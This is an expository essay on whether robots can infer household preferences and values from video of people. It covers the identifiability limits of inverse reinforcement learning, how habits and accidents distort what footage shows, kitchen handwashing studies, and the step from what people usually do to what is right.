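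To score the same behaviour near 1 in some homes and near 0 in others, the model also needs information that identifies each household's practice. Knowing the country isn't enough, because neighbours do things differently too. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (2025) introduces a benchmark of 15 household activities in tidying, cleaning, packing and loading, where people's preferences typically differ. One sample preference, which nationality doesn't determine, is for everything to lie flat on the table instead of in a stack.

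The household could state its rules. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for robots in everyday social situations, includes household rules in the instructions to the model that controls the robot. A model might do well just because the rules match common custom, so the researchers reversed the relevant rules in 11 scenarios. Of 57 combinations of model and scenario, 56 still passed. This is strong evidence that a plainly stated rule can override what a model has learned about usual practice, although the researchers had selected at least some of the combinations because the model had succeeded under the original rules.

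The models in LUDIUS choose what the robot does, and a model that scores the robot may not respond as well to a stated rule. When Elle prompted text reward models to reflect a particular group's preferences, the prompts didn't overcome the models' biases. The two results don't contradict each other, because Elle's models are older and naming a group is vaguer than stating a rule. Researchers could use the paired test to help settle the matter, by adding the household's rule to the task description and checking whether A_g rises in the homes that use Y.

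Somebody also has to supply the rules. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) points out that asking people to configure a robot themselves puts the work on them and disadvantages those without the time, technical skill or confidence to do it. A robot could try to infer the household's preferences instead, but the paper lists biased models of users among the main risks of personalisation. A robot that sees steel plates in the cupboard and concludes that the family wants setting Y would be relying on a stereotype. Watching the family set its own table would be better evidence, as long as their behaviour reflects their preferences.

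## Can a person's goal be read off what they do?

People guess each other's goals all the time. If a man picks up a wet plate and reaches for a towel, he presumably wants the plate dry. Researchers who learn rewards from footage rely on the same kind of guess. They assume that people act to bring something about and choose reasonably good ways of doing it, and conclude that the reward that best explains what people did describes their goal.

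Ma and colleagues adopted the first premise for VIP, that human videos "naturally contain goal-directed behavior". The second premise is that people take the best path to their goal. Ma and colleagues show that VIP places earlier frames further from the goal when the person does this, but that guarantee doesn't cover someone who wanders around the kitchen first. Both premises are roughly true of much of daily life, but it doesn't follow that a person's goal can be read off what they do, because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well.

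### One walk to the sink, many goals

Suppose a woman carries a cup from the table to the sink. She may want to put the cup in the sink, clear the table, or look out of the window above the sink. Her walk would be the best thing to do under a reward for any of these. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. Its most extreme case is the reward that is always 0, under which all behaviour is equally good. They suggest picking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which rules out the zero reward. But they present this as a heuristic, and a person's real goal needn't be the one with the widest margin.

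Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that adding a constant to a reward or doubling it doesn't change which behaviour is best. More varied observations can remove other ambiguities. If the woman also brings cups to the sink from the garden, she can't be doing it just to clear the table. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if a person chooses well but with some randomness, an observer can recover their reward, up to a constant, by seeing them pursue it in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience about later rewards.

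These results depend on knowing how the person turns wants into actions. An observer of a real person has to work that out as well as what the person wants.

### A cup on the counter

Suppose a collection of footage shows that someone who has finished their coffee leaves the cup on the counter 80% of the time and puts it in the dishwasher 20% of the time. A common model of such choices, noisy rationality, makes better options exponentially more likely. With an extra term for habit, it gives

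ln(P_counter / P_dishwasher) = β(R_counter − R_dishwasher) + h

Here each P is the probability of a choice, and each R is how much the person wants its result. β is the person's rationality, or how reliably they pick the option they want more. The term h is the pull of habit towards the counter, regardless of what they want. The footage provides only the value of the left side, which is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

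| Explanation | β | h | R_counter − R_dishwasher | Predicted share on the counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person prefers the counter | 1 | 0 | 1.39 | 80% |
| The person prefers the dishwasher but has a strong habit | 1 | 3 | −1.61 | 80% |
| The person prefers the dishwasher but tends to do the opposite of what they want | −1 | 0 | −1.39 | 80% |

All three explanations fit the video equally well. In the second, habit makes the odds of the person choosing the counter about 20 times higher. Without that habit, the person would use the dishwasher about 83% of the time.

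More footage of the same kind would make the estimate of 1.39 more precise, but it wouldn't show how much of that figure comes from preference and how much from habit. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind couldn't single out one correct answer.

A robot that maximises the first reward will leave every cup on the counter, while one that maximises the second will put every cup in the dishwasher. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers usually assume people choose optimally or with random errors, which in this example means setting h to 0. That gives a definite answer, the counter, but the answer depends as much on the assumption as on the footage. Psychologists would have to judge whether a habit as strong as 3 is realistic.

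### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann generalise the problem by describing a person as a reward plus a *planner*, a rule that turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. In the cup example, β and h make up the planner. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour. The theorem holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

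Most of these planners are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that preferring simple explanations, which is how scientists routinely discard absurd ones, doesn't help rule them out. For example, someone who closes drawers could be explained in three absurd ways. She might want nothing and move that way regardless. She might want each exact movement for its own sake and always get what she wants. Or she might want to avoid each movement and always do what she wants least.

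The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Running an explanation's planner on its reward reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a bare description of the behaviour. Each absurd explanation is that description plus a line or two of code, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. An explanation that people would accept must also specify which actions were slips and how strong each bias is. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of their behaviour would have to include that difference.

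Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the minimum length, provided the programming language is reasonable, since somebody could design a language in which the right explanation is a single character. They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer. They also prove that reversing both the reward and the planner barely changes the length. Simplicity therefore isn't enough to tell whether the woman likes closed drawers, or hates them and always acts against her own wishes.

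In the cup example, a preference for simplicity favors the explanation without a habit term, because it uses one fewer number. But leaving habits out of an explanation is no evidence that the person has none.

The theorem concerns what behaviour can establish without other assumptions, so it doesn't make it likely that people secretly hate closed drawers. In practice everyone makes some assumptions, but these have to come from somewhere other than the footage. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as a sensible way of getting it.

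### What the camera leaves out

Even when people plan well and don't act out of habit, footage can mislead because it often doesn't show what else they could have done. Suppose the dishwasher is broken or full of clean plates three-quarters of the times a person finishes a coffee. When it is available, they put the cup in it 80% of the time. Overall, the cup goes into the dishwasher 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of the time and onto the counter the other 80%. These are the same figures as before, but now the person prefers the dishwasher by 1.39.

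A camera on the person's head would record a closed dishwasher door, but not that the machine broke down on Tuesday or that the person remembers this. A label such as "put down cup" leaves out both facts too.

The same action can serve opposite goals, depending on what the person believes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he is betting confidently. Alice stays in the game. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he holds the winning cards. Alice acts rationally in both cases.

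An observer could learn more by watching Alice play when she knows what Bob is holding. The kitchen equivalent would be footage of the same person on a day when the dishwasher is clearly working and empty. A large collection may well contain such footage, but somebody would have to label the dishwasher's state before a model could use it.

### The last apple

Economists infer what people want in a similar way, called revealed preference. If a shopper buys tea when coffee is also available, the economist records that the shopper ranks tea at least as high as coffee. As *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, the theory starts from choices and treats the preference ordering as a formal summary of them. The main test is consistency, so someone who picks tea over coffee shouldn't pick coffee over tea when a third drink is added to the menu.

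The economist Amartya Sen objected that this test can't be applied to choices alone. A dinner guest who likes apples might decline the last one in the fruit bowl to be polite, but take one if there were two. Judged only by her choices, she is inconsistent, because she prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. A reward fitted to video of polite guests could wrongly reflect that people don't want the last apple, and a robot serving dinner might then take it away.

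Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, show that the theory can accommodate such cases by adding a list of forbidden choices, such as taking the apple when only one is left. The guest's choice then only has to be the best of the permitted options, so leaving the last apple no longer counts as evidence that the guest doesn't want it. This is a reasonable fix, but somebody has to supply the list. If the list forbade everything that people didn't do, any behaviour would fit any preference, much as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

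In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", Sen made the broader complaint that economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to describe the person's interests, welfare, moral judgements and actual choices. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asks, in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces. His main example of how these can differ is commitment, which "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare", as *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes him. A man who scrubs a shared bathroom at midnight because it is his turn may gain nothing from doing it then. A robot trained on video of him could not infer that the aim was a clean bathroom and that he cleaned it at midnight only because of the rota.

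Some economists answer that Sen has misread the theory. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, examines their argument that revealed preference theory is compatible with people having motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes one version of this view, in which a preference is just a pattern in somebody's choices and doesn't cause them. This may be enough for an economist forecasting coffee sales, but it is much less helpful for robots. If "the person prefers the counter" only means that cups usually end up there, the footage does establish that preference, but the preference gives a robot no reason to put more cups there.

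### How people manage it

People nevertheless infer goals from behaviour every day, and often agree about them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested a mathematical account of how they do it. Participants watched a dot, supposedly an alien, move through a simple maze towards one of three marked places, and rated how likely each place was to be its goal. The researchers compared these ratings with a model that works out how a sensible alien would move towards each goal and then reasons backwards with Bayes' rule:

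P(goal | actions, setting) ∝ P(actions | goal, setting) × P(goal | setting)

The first factor on the right is how well the goal predicts the movements, assuming the same noisy rationality as in the cup example. The second is how plausible the goal was before the movements were observed.

The best version of the model matched people's judgements closely, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.95 in a second experiment, where participants judged what the alien had been aiming for earlier on its path, and 0.96 in a third, where they predicted its next route. A much cruder rule, that the alien is heading for whatever it last moved towards, did nearly as well in the first two experiments (0.96 and 0.91) but poorly in the third (0.54).

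The participants took account of what the alien could have done but didn't. In one maze, the alien walked around a solid wall, and people thought goals A and B about equally likely. In another, it took the same path, but a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to B. People now thought B less likely, since an alien heading there would have used the gap. Video lacks this information about alternatives when the camera can't show whether the dishwasher works.

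The experiments show how people guess goals, but not how often they guess correctly, because the aliens had no goals and only followed paths the researchers had drawn. The participants also knew that each alien was pursuing something, and in the first two experiments they could see all the possible goals. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an infinite number of goals can explain any behaviour, and that inferring a goal requires strong prior assumptions.

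In the cup example, the choice between preference and habit depends entirely on those assumptions. Both explanations predict that the cup will be on the counter 80% of the time, so the first factor in Bayes' rule is the same for both. An observer who starts out thinking that habit is three times as likely as preference will still think so after watching every clip.

Armstrong and Mindermann see people's agreement about each other's goals as a reason for optimism. Their theorem applies to people as well as machines, so people who agree must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Researchers could try to build the same assumptions into a robot, and models trained on large amounts of human writing have presumably learned many of them already. For example, assuming that people rarely work hard for things they hate would eliminate the third row of the table.

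But it wouldn't show which of the other two rows is correct. One observer might think the coffee drinker is happy with cups on the counter, and another that the drinker means to put them away but never does. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and other work in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Shared assumptions seem to work best for the obvious cases.

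A simpler option is to ask the coffee drinker. An answer such as "I keep meaning to use the dishwasher" is also behaviour, and a strange enough model of how the person plans could reconcile it with a different goal. But assuming that people are mostly sincere about such things is much safer than assuming they have no habits. The volunteers in HD-EPIC were told to say why they did things where relevant, so they may have supplied some information of this kind.

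### More people and more kitchens

Variation can also help separate preference from habit. Suppose the coffee drinker moves house. If they prefer the counter, about 80% of their cups should still end up there. If they prefer the dishwasher and the move breaks their habit, the share should fall to about 17%. A few dozen clips would be enough to detect such a large difference.

The test works only if moving house removes the habit without changing the preference. If the new dishwasher is closer to the table, a small share of dishes left on the counter could mean only that the person likes to save effort. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann say that watching someone in many environments won't necessarily resolve the problem, though it would if the person always chose optimally.

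Researchers can make such assumptions explicit. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries to learn a person's biases from their behaviour in many environments, assuming that they plan in the same way in similar environments. This would help with the house move if the similarities were clear. But someone who consistently did the opposite of what they wanted would also satisfy this assumption, so researchers would need another one to exclude that case. Ruling out implausible rewards in advance may not help much either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a mathematical study of what behaviour leaves undetermined, finds that adding prior knowledge about the true reward does not change its analysis much.

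Some clips are better evidence of a person's goal than others. In the third maze experiment, people became more confident that the alien wanted to visit a place when it made a long detour to get there, and when it did so from several starting points. By the same reasoning, someone who carries a cup down two flights of stairs to the dishwasher probably wants it there. Leaving a cup on the nearest surface is much weaker evidence, because a person with almost any goal unrelated to cups would do the same. DVD, VIP and the motion-based reward give no extra weight to clips that show such effort.

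Footage of many people helps separate goals from habits only if their habits differ, but in nearly every kitchen the easy option is to leave a cup where you finished drinking from it. Combining their footage also assumes that they want the same thing.

### How much does a robot need to know?

A robot may be useful without understanding people deeply. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes a range. At the ambitious end, an AI system learns a person's very long-term preferences well enough to keep pursuing them after the person has died. At the narrow end, it learns the person's smaller, immediate goals, such as scheduling an appointment.

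Closing a drawer is a very narrow goal. If a user tells a robot to close one, its training videos only need to show what a closing drawer looks like. It doesn't matter whether the people in them wanted their drawers closed or pushed them shut out of habit. DVD, VIP and the motion-based reward mostly work this way, since a user or researcher chooses the task with a clip, a picture or a label. The theorem is therefore much less of a problem for these systems than it first appears.

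Narrow goals are safer mainly when somebody states them. If the robot has to infer even a narrow goal from footage, all three explanations of the cup are still possible. The same ambiguity remains when the instruction is broad. A robot told to tidy the kitchen has to decide where the cups go, and if its reward comes from footage in which 80% of cups stay on the counter, it may leave them all there.

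## How much of what people do on camera is habit?

A robot that learns from people to leave cups on the counter is making a mistake only if those people would rather have the cups in the dishwasher. To test whether behaviour like this is a habit, psychologists teach someone to do something for a reward, make the reward undesirable, and see whether the person carries on. If so, the behaviour is a habit, triggered by a familiar situation even when the person no longer wants the result.

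### The devaluation test

In a common laboratory version of this outcome devaluation test, participants learn to press keys to earn two kinds of snack. They then eat one of the snacks until they no longer want it, and go back to the keys. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that researchers give no rewards at this last stage so that participants can't learn anything new about the outcome. Participants who now press less for the snack they ate were pressing to get it, while those who press as much as before were pressing out of habit.

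Many experiments have produced habits in rats by giving them a lot of practice, but people are harder to study. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to create habits in people through extra practice. In *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026), Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues suspected that many people who kept pressing for food in earlier experiments still wanted it, perhaps to eat later. They used money instead of food, and made one of the outcomes lose participants money. Most of the 107 students adjusted to the change, whether they had practised for one day or three, and those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

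The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *The Pull of the Past* (Neal, Wood and colleagues, 2011), in which people at a campus cinema received popcorn that was either fresh or seven days old. People who seldom ate popcorn at the cinema ate much less of the stale kind. Those who usually had popcorn there ate about 63% of the box either way, although they also disliked the stale popcorn. In a meeting room, even people with a strong cinema habit ate less stale popcorn than fresh. The evidence is not overwhelming, because the habitual eaters in the cinema also ate slightly less of the stale popcorn. That difference was about a third as large as for people with weak habits and could have been chance.

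Ordinary video seldom contains a test like this. If a woman who gave up sugar last week absent-mindedly stirs a spoonful into her tea, the camera records somebody making sweet tea. To recognize the habit, a viewer would have to know that she no longer wants sugar. Usually people still want the results of their habits, so habit and intention produce the same footage. The popcorn study could separate them only because the researchers controlled the freshness, asked people how much they liked the popcorn and weighed the boxes.

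Another standard test makes the action prevent the reward instead of producing it. Footage might occasionally show something similar, such as a person reaching for the handle of a new automatic tap and shutting the water off. But Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tried this test on people and give the result in their title, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

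### Counting habits

Diaries give a rough idea of how common habits are. Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, gave students at a Texas university watches that chimed every hour. At each chime, the students wrote down what they were doing and thinking, how often they had done it in the past month, and whether they usually did it in the same place. An action counted as a habit if the student did it "just about every day" and usually in the same location. By that measure, habits made up 35% of actions in a one-day study of 70 students, who listed one action per chime, and 43% in a two-day study of 209 students, who could list several. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits a repeat performance*, put the figure at about 45%, based on diaries from students and other members of the public.

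These figures measure repetition, not whether people would keep doing something after its outcome lost its value. A father who cooks in the same kitchen every evening has a habit by this definition, but he would presumably stop if his family had already eaten. Wood and colleagues discuss a related objection from the psychologist Icek Ajzen, who argued that past behaviour may predict future behaviour only because surveys measure people's intentions badly. They reply that past behaviour is a better predictor than intentions mainly for things people do repeatedly in stable settings, as one would expect from a theory of habit.

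The diaries also show that habits need less attention. In the one-day study, the students were thinking about something unrelated during 60% of their habitual actions and 29% of their other actions. But a student who thinks about an exam in the shower may still have wanted the shower. *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, a commentary on a later review by Wood and others, argues that the review dismisses goal-directed explanations of habitual behaviour too easily.

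A newer study, *How habitual is everyday life?* (Rebar, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), asked 105 people in the UK and Australia about habit and intention separately, six times a day for a week. They reported starting 65% of their actions out of habit, carrying out 88% in a habitual way, and intending 76%. A person can start an action deliberately and still carry it out habitually. In an example from *What is habit and how can it be used to change real-world behaviour?* (Gardner, Rebar and colleagues, 2024), someone may consciously decide to take a shower and then go through the usual sequence of turning on the water, soaking and lathering without thinking about it.

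The percentages from Rebar and colleagues add up to more than 100, so at least 41% of actions (65 + 76 − 100) both started out of habit and matched the person's intention. At most 24% (100 − 76) can have been habits that didn't match it. For a robot learning from footage, this figure is much more relevant than the 65%, and more reassuring. It suggests that somebody who wants their cups in the dishwasher but leaves four out of five on the counter is unusual. But these are people's own reports, and an average over all actions is weak evidence about any particular one.

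### Accidents

Some of what people do on camera is neither habitual nor intended. *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* (2019) introduces 20,338 clips, more than 50 hours of video, scraped from YouTube compilations of people's failures. Some people in the clips lack the skill for what they are attempting, some plan badly, and some don't see what is coming. According to *Tragedy Plus Time* (2022), paid workers marked the moment when each action stopped being goal-directed. That paper excludes clips without an accident and clips where the accident comes at the very start or end, which leaves about 7,800 labelled videos.

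*Learning Goals from Failure* (2020) adds written descriptions to compilations of failure videos, saying what the people were trying to do and how it went wrong. The idea is that a model can't learn the difference between an action and a goal if it is trained only on video of people succeeding. Training on these failures may well help a reward detect a dropped tray. It can't show how often people drop trays, because the people who made the compilations were looking for failures. It probably doesn't help much with habits, because a person who leaves a cup on the counter out of habit does it smoothly and shows no surprise at the result.

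### Raw turkey and unwashed hands

In 2017, researchers working for the US Department of Agriculture filmed 383 people in North Carolina making turkey burgers and a salad in test kitchens with six cameras each. The study excluded anyone with food safety training. *Food Safety Consumer Research Project* (Cates, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reports that the participants signed consent forms and received a $75 gift card, but that the researchers initially told them the purpose was to test recipes. They learned the real purpose after the meal and could then withdraw their data.

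In the recordings that the researchers could analyse, people needed to wash their hands 2,249 times, for instance between touching raw turkey and touching something else. They tried to do so 708 times (31%). Only 26 of these attempts met the official standard, which requires wetting the hands, rubbing them with soap for at least 20 seconds, rinsing, and drying them on a clean single-use towel. All 26 came before the cooking started, so nobody met the standard after handling the raw meat.

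In its preliminary results, USDA said that people failed to wash their hands correctly 97% of the time. The final figures imply a failure rate of nearly 99%, counting the occasions when people didn't try. The standard is strict, though, and ten seconds with soap is better than nothing, so the low number of attempts is probably more informative. To track the effects of these lapses, the researchers had mixed a harmless virus into the turkey, and they swabbed the kitchen afterwards. About half of the participants had spread the virus to spice containers, and 6% to the lettuce.

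Presumably hardly anyone wanted raw turkey juice in their salad, but that doesn't prove that habit was the cause. Some people may not have known when to wash, or may have thought the risk was small. The last round of the research, in which 251 people cooked breakfast, provides some evidence. Cates, Viator and colleagues (2023), in *Food Safety Consumer Research Project*, report that 89% of participants said they had washed their hands before cooking, but observers saw only 42% to 44% try. The observers didn't count people who touched a drawer or a counter first, which may explain part of the gap. Of the 28 people who admitted not washing, 15 said they forgot. One would expect people to forget if nothing in their routine prompted them to wash, but their answers are not a devaluation test.

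Thermometer use is another hint that people's omissions are not settled preferences. In the turkey study, 75% of participants who first watched a three-minute video about using a thermometer checked their burgers with one, compared with 34% of those who hadn't watched it. Handwashing, which the video didn't mention, was about the same in both groups. Being in a test kitchen may also have changed what people did. In the breakfast study, 51 of the 116 people who owned a thermometer and used one in the test kitchen said they didn't usually do so for sausage patties at home. Footage from people's own kitchens might therefore show even fewer precautions.

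### What a reward would learn from the cooks

Suppose researchers trained a robot's reward on recordings like these and labeled them all "making a turkey burger". DVD would learn to treat cooks who wash their hands and cooks who don't as doing the same task, much as it does with people who slam a drawer and people who ease it shut. But the robot needs to wash too, because its gripper can carry bacteria from turkey to lettuce. If the collection also had a separate "washing hands" category, the network might even give the robot a lower score for stopping at the sink, because that looks like a different task.

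A reward based on remaining time, such as VIP, would give a robot no incentive to wash. Say a cook who has just put the patties in the pan needs another 60 seconds to finish the salad, or 90 seconds with a 30-second wash. If 31% of cooks wash, the average time remaining is about 69 seconds. Without discounting, a robot that goes to the sink loses 21 points, because it now looks 90 seconds from the end. It then earns 30 points while it washes, for a net gain of 9. A robot that skips the sink and starts on the lettuce gains the same 9 points immediately. Washing therefore takes an extra half a minute for the same reward, and discounting makes it the worse choice.

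The motion-based reward from Verghese and Atkeson depends on which objects the software treats as relevant. If these are the turkey, the pan and the lettuce, washing earns no reward because it moves none of them. If the tap is included, a robot could earn the full reward for turning it on, even though most cooks in the footage leave it alone. The minority who turn it on make the average movement small but still in the "on" direction, and the reward counts only direction.

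None of these rewards depends on whether the gripper ends up clean, because bacteria don't show up on video. The object-pairing reward from Nagarajan and Grauman could even encourage contamination. Cooks who season raw turkey handle the meat and the spice jar together, so the robot would earn a bonus for bringing the two together.

### When more footage makes the answer worse

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan use a mathematical model of people with inconsistent preferences to explain how behaviour can mislead an observer in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In the model, each website user has an impulsive side, which goes for whatever appeals at the moment, and a deliberate side, which considers whether it is worth the time. The website only has a record of what the user does. If its designers treat all of this behaviour as evidence of what the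 user wants and adjust the site to get more of it, people may spend longer there and benefit less.

A cook can be inconsistent in a similar way. Suppose she washes her hands 90% of the time when she is thinking about it and 20% of the time when she isn't. If she is thinking about it on a fraction a of occasions, the footage will show her washing at the rate

0.9a + 0.2(1 − a)

On the first day of filming, the camera makes her self-conscious, so a is 0.5 and she washes 55% of the time. After that she forgets about the camera, a falls to 0.1, and she washes 27% of the time. One day of footage gives an estimate of 55%, and ten days give about 30%. The longer recording gives a more precise estimate, but it is further from the 90% she would choose if she were paying attention.

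More footage makes the inference worse here because a larger share of the later footage shows her acting without thinking. As with the coffee drinker's house move, footage from a new kitchen could improve the estimate, because she would have to think more there. A company that pays only for smooth clips is probably selecting for habitual actions.

### Asking the person who did it

Researchers can learn what people meant to do by having them describe their own footage. Damen and colleagues believe that the EPIC-KITCHENS narrations reflect the volunteers' "true intention", because the people who performed the actions were the best qualified to label them. That is plausible, since a volunteer who opened three cupboards knows that she was looking for the salt.

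But the volunteers had little opportunity to say so. They were told to use short phrases in the present tense, such as "cut kiwi", and the average phrase is 2.8 words long. They also wrote or spoke one sentence about the overall goal or activity in each recording, which is probably better evidence of intent. Besides the timing errors and gaps described earlier, narration is limited because people describe what they did, so somebody who forgot to wash their hands won't mention it.

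Narrators can also be wrong about their own reasons. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory feelings, elusive habits*, studied when 112 US students drank coffee and whether 809 adults helped in an online experiment. Habit strength predicted behaviour at least as well as inner states such as mood, but participants emphasised the inner states when explaining what they did. Offering them money for accurate answers didn't correct this. A volunteer who makes coffee at nine every morning may therefore say she made it because she was tired. She could still be right that she wanted coffee, which matters more for teaching a robot than why she made it.

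### Labels from strangers

Other projects rely on annotators who weren't there. For *EgoIntent* (2026), annotators divided Ego4D videos into steps of at most ten seconds, each ending before the result was visible, and wrote down what the camera wearer was trying to do and how it would advance the larger task. Reviewers checked that each step had one coherent immediate goal. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can anticipate what people will do next, but the procedure treats every step as having a goal, so it can't identify the steps that people carry out from habit alone. Mazar and Wood found that people also overlook habit when they explain somebody else's behaviour, so outside annotators share the narrator's bias and lack the narrator's knowledge.

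Labels can also describe how the parts of an activity fit together. Ego4D Goal-Step labels goals, steps and substeps in part of Ego4D. According to *HiERO* (2025), it covers 480 hours of video and about 48,000 segments. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (2026) uses labels that mark some steps as non-essential, meaning they appear in the video but the goal doesn't require them. *Improving Proactive AI Assistance with Hierarchical Procedural Understanding* (2026) uses a language model for this sorting and instructs it to keep supporting steps, such as fetching an ingredient, and drop things like an unrelated conversation.

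This kind of sorting would remove the forty-second phone call that distorted the progress labels earlier. It could also remove handwashing, because a burger is finished whether or not the cook washed their hands. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* keeps the non-essential steps in its source videos, partly to reduce the risk of deleting critical actions. Labels can't restore a step the cook skipped unless somebody compares the footage with an outside list, such as a food safety guide.

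### Rewarding the result, or asking what it should be

Verghese and Atkeson aim to reward outcomes instead of motions. This filters out many habits in how people carry out a task, such as which hand they use to hold a pan, and these are the more common kind of habit in Rebar and colleagues' figures. It doesn't filter out the habits that determine which tasks people do, so if people habitually leave cups on the counter, that will still count as a good outcome.

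The outcome that matters in handwashing is clean food, but a camera can't record whether food is clean. A robot rewarded when swabs test clean could learn to wash its gripper even if nobody in its training footage had washed their hands. But someone would first have to decide that contamination was worth measuring, and then take the swabs.

Researchers can also ask people what they want. The breakfast study shows that people don't reliably report their own handwashing, but the 89% who said they had washed their hands probably thought they should have. People can say whether a robot should wash its gripper after touching raw meat without remembering what they did themselves or explaining why. Some will give whatever answer sounds responsible, and answering such questions about every chore would be tedious. Researchers also have to think of the question, which is harder if they are working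 from footage in which almost nobody washes.

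## Does what people usually do show what they think is right?

A few days of video from one kitchen may mislead a robot about what the cook wants, but the whole record of human life might be a better guide. Stuart Russell, who set out inverse reinforcement learning with Andrew Ng, has long argued that machines should learn what people value from that record. Russell (2017) wrote on a conference slide, "The best source of information about human values is human behavior."

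Russell wants machines to do more than count what people do. In an essay for Edge, an online science magazine, he writes that there is plenty of data about human actions and, "crucially, about our attitudes to those actions". He compares this to customary international law, which comes from what states regularly do out of a sense of obligation, not just for convenience. In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, a TED talk, Russell (2017) adds that most of what people write about is "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it".

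### Learning from bad conduct without copying it

People also behave badly, but Russell argues that a machine can learn from bad conduct without copying it. Someone who raids the fridge at night doesn't want a robot that raids the fridge. The robot should work out the person's motives, and perhaps help them resist. If a passport official takes bribes to pay for his children's schooling, the robot should learn that he wants them to go to school, and help with that. Russell also points out that when the Go champion Lee Sedol played a losing move against a computer, it didn't mean he wanted to lose.

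This is a good answer to the objection that such a machine would just copy people, but it depends on the machine having a model of why people act as they do. Russell says this would take "a very complicated model" of human thinking and its limits. The reward methods in use include nothing like it. If researchers trained DVD on clips of officials accepting envelopes, it would give a robot a high score for accepting an envelope.

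Russell also has a modest idea of the values a machine would learn. He means "whatever it is that the human would prefer their life to be like", which is not the same as moral value. Morality matters because his robot has to respect everybody's preferences and weigh them against each other, and he looks to economists, sociologists and moral philosophers for ways to do that. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that inverse reinforcement learning can achieve this. In a column that the Santa Fe Institute summarises, she argues that kindness and good behaviour depend on context far more than the skills machines had learned this way, such as playing video games and doing backflips.

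### From "usually" to "right"

Someone who wanted to go straight from footage to morality, without Russell's precautions, would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. In the footage, people usually do X.
2. They do X because they want what it brings about.
3. They think that what they want is right.
4. Whatever people think is right is right.
5. So a robot ought to do X.

If the sample of homes is unrepresentative, the opening claim may be false of people in general, and people may do things out of habit without wanting to. They can also want to do something without thinking it right. A man may want the last slice of cake, take it, and think he should have left it for his sister. The cooks who overstated their handwashing probably thought they should wash their hands more often than they did.

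Social psychologists distinguish between a *descriptive norm*, which is what people commonly do, and an *injunctive norm*, which is what people approve of. The two usually agree, which is the best reason to take common practice seriously. Suppose that, of 100 things people might do around the house, others approve of 80 and disapprove of 20. If 60 of the approved things are common but only 3 of the disapproved ones are, then people approve of 60 of the 63 common things, or 95%. A robot with no other information would do well to follow common practice, but it couldn't tell which three things to avoid, and those might be the ones that do the most harm.

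Inferring what is right from what people think is right raises a different problem. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals pass from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how one follows from the other. Facts about behaviour don't imply any duty unless somebody adds a premise about what ought to happen. For example, a designer who observes that people leave their shoes in the hall can conclude that a robot should put shoes there only by adding a premise, such as that a robot ought to put things where the household expects them.

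Hume's point applies to injunctive norms too, because what people approve of is also just a fact about them. Many societies have approved of beating children. A designer who makes a robot follow popular approval has therefore made a moral choice, though it may be a reasonable one, especially if the robot would otherwise follow the designer's own opinions in other people's kitchens.

### Where the forks go

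Common practice does settle some questions about what to do. In many countries people lay the fork to the left of the plate, and guests reach for it there, though the left has no other advantage. If more than half the guests expect the fork on the left, a robot will suit more of them by laying it there than by laying it on the right. Footage of similar people laying tables is a sensible way to estimate what share of guests expect it on the left.

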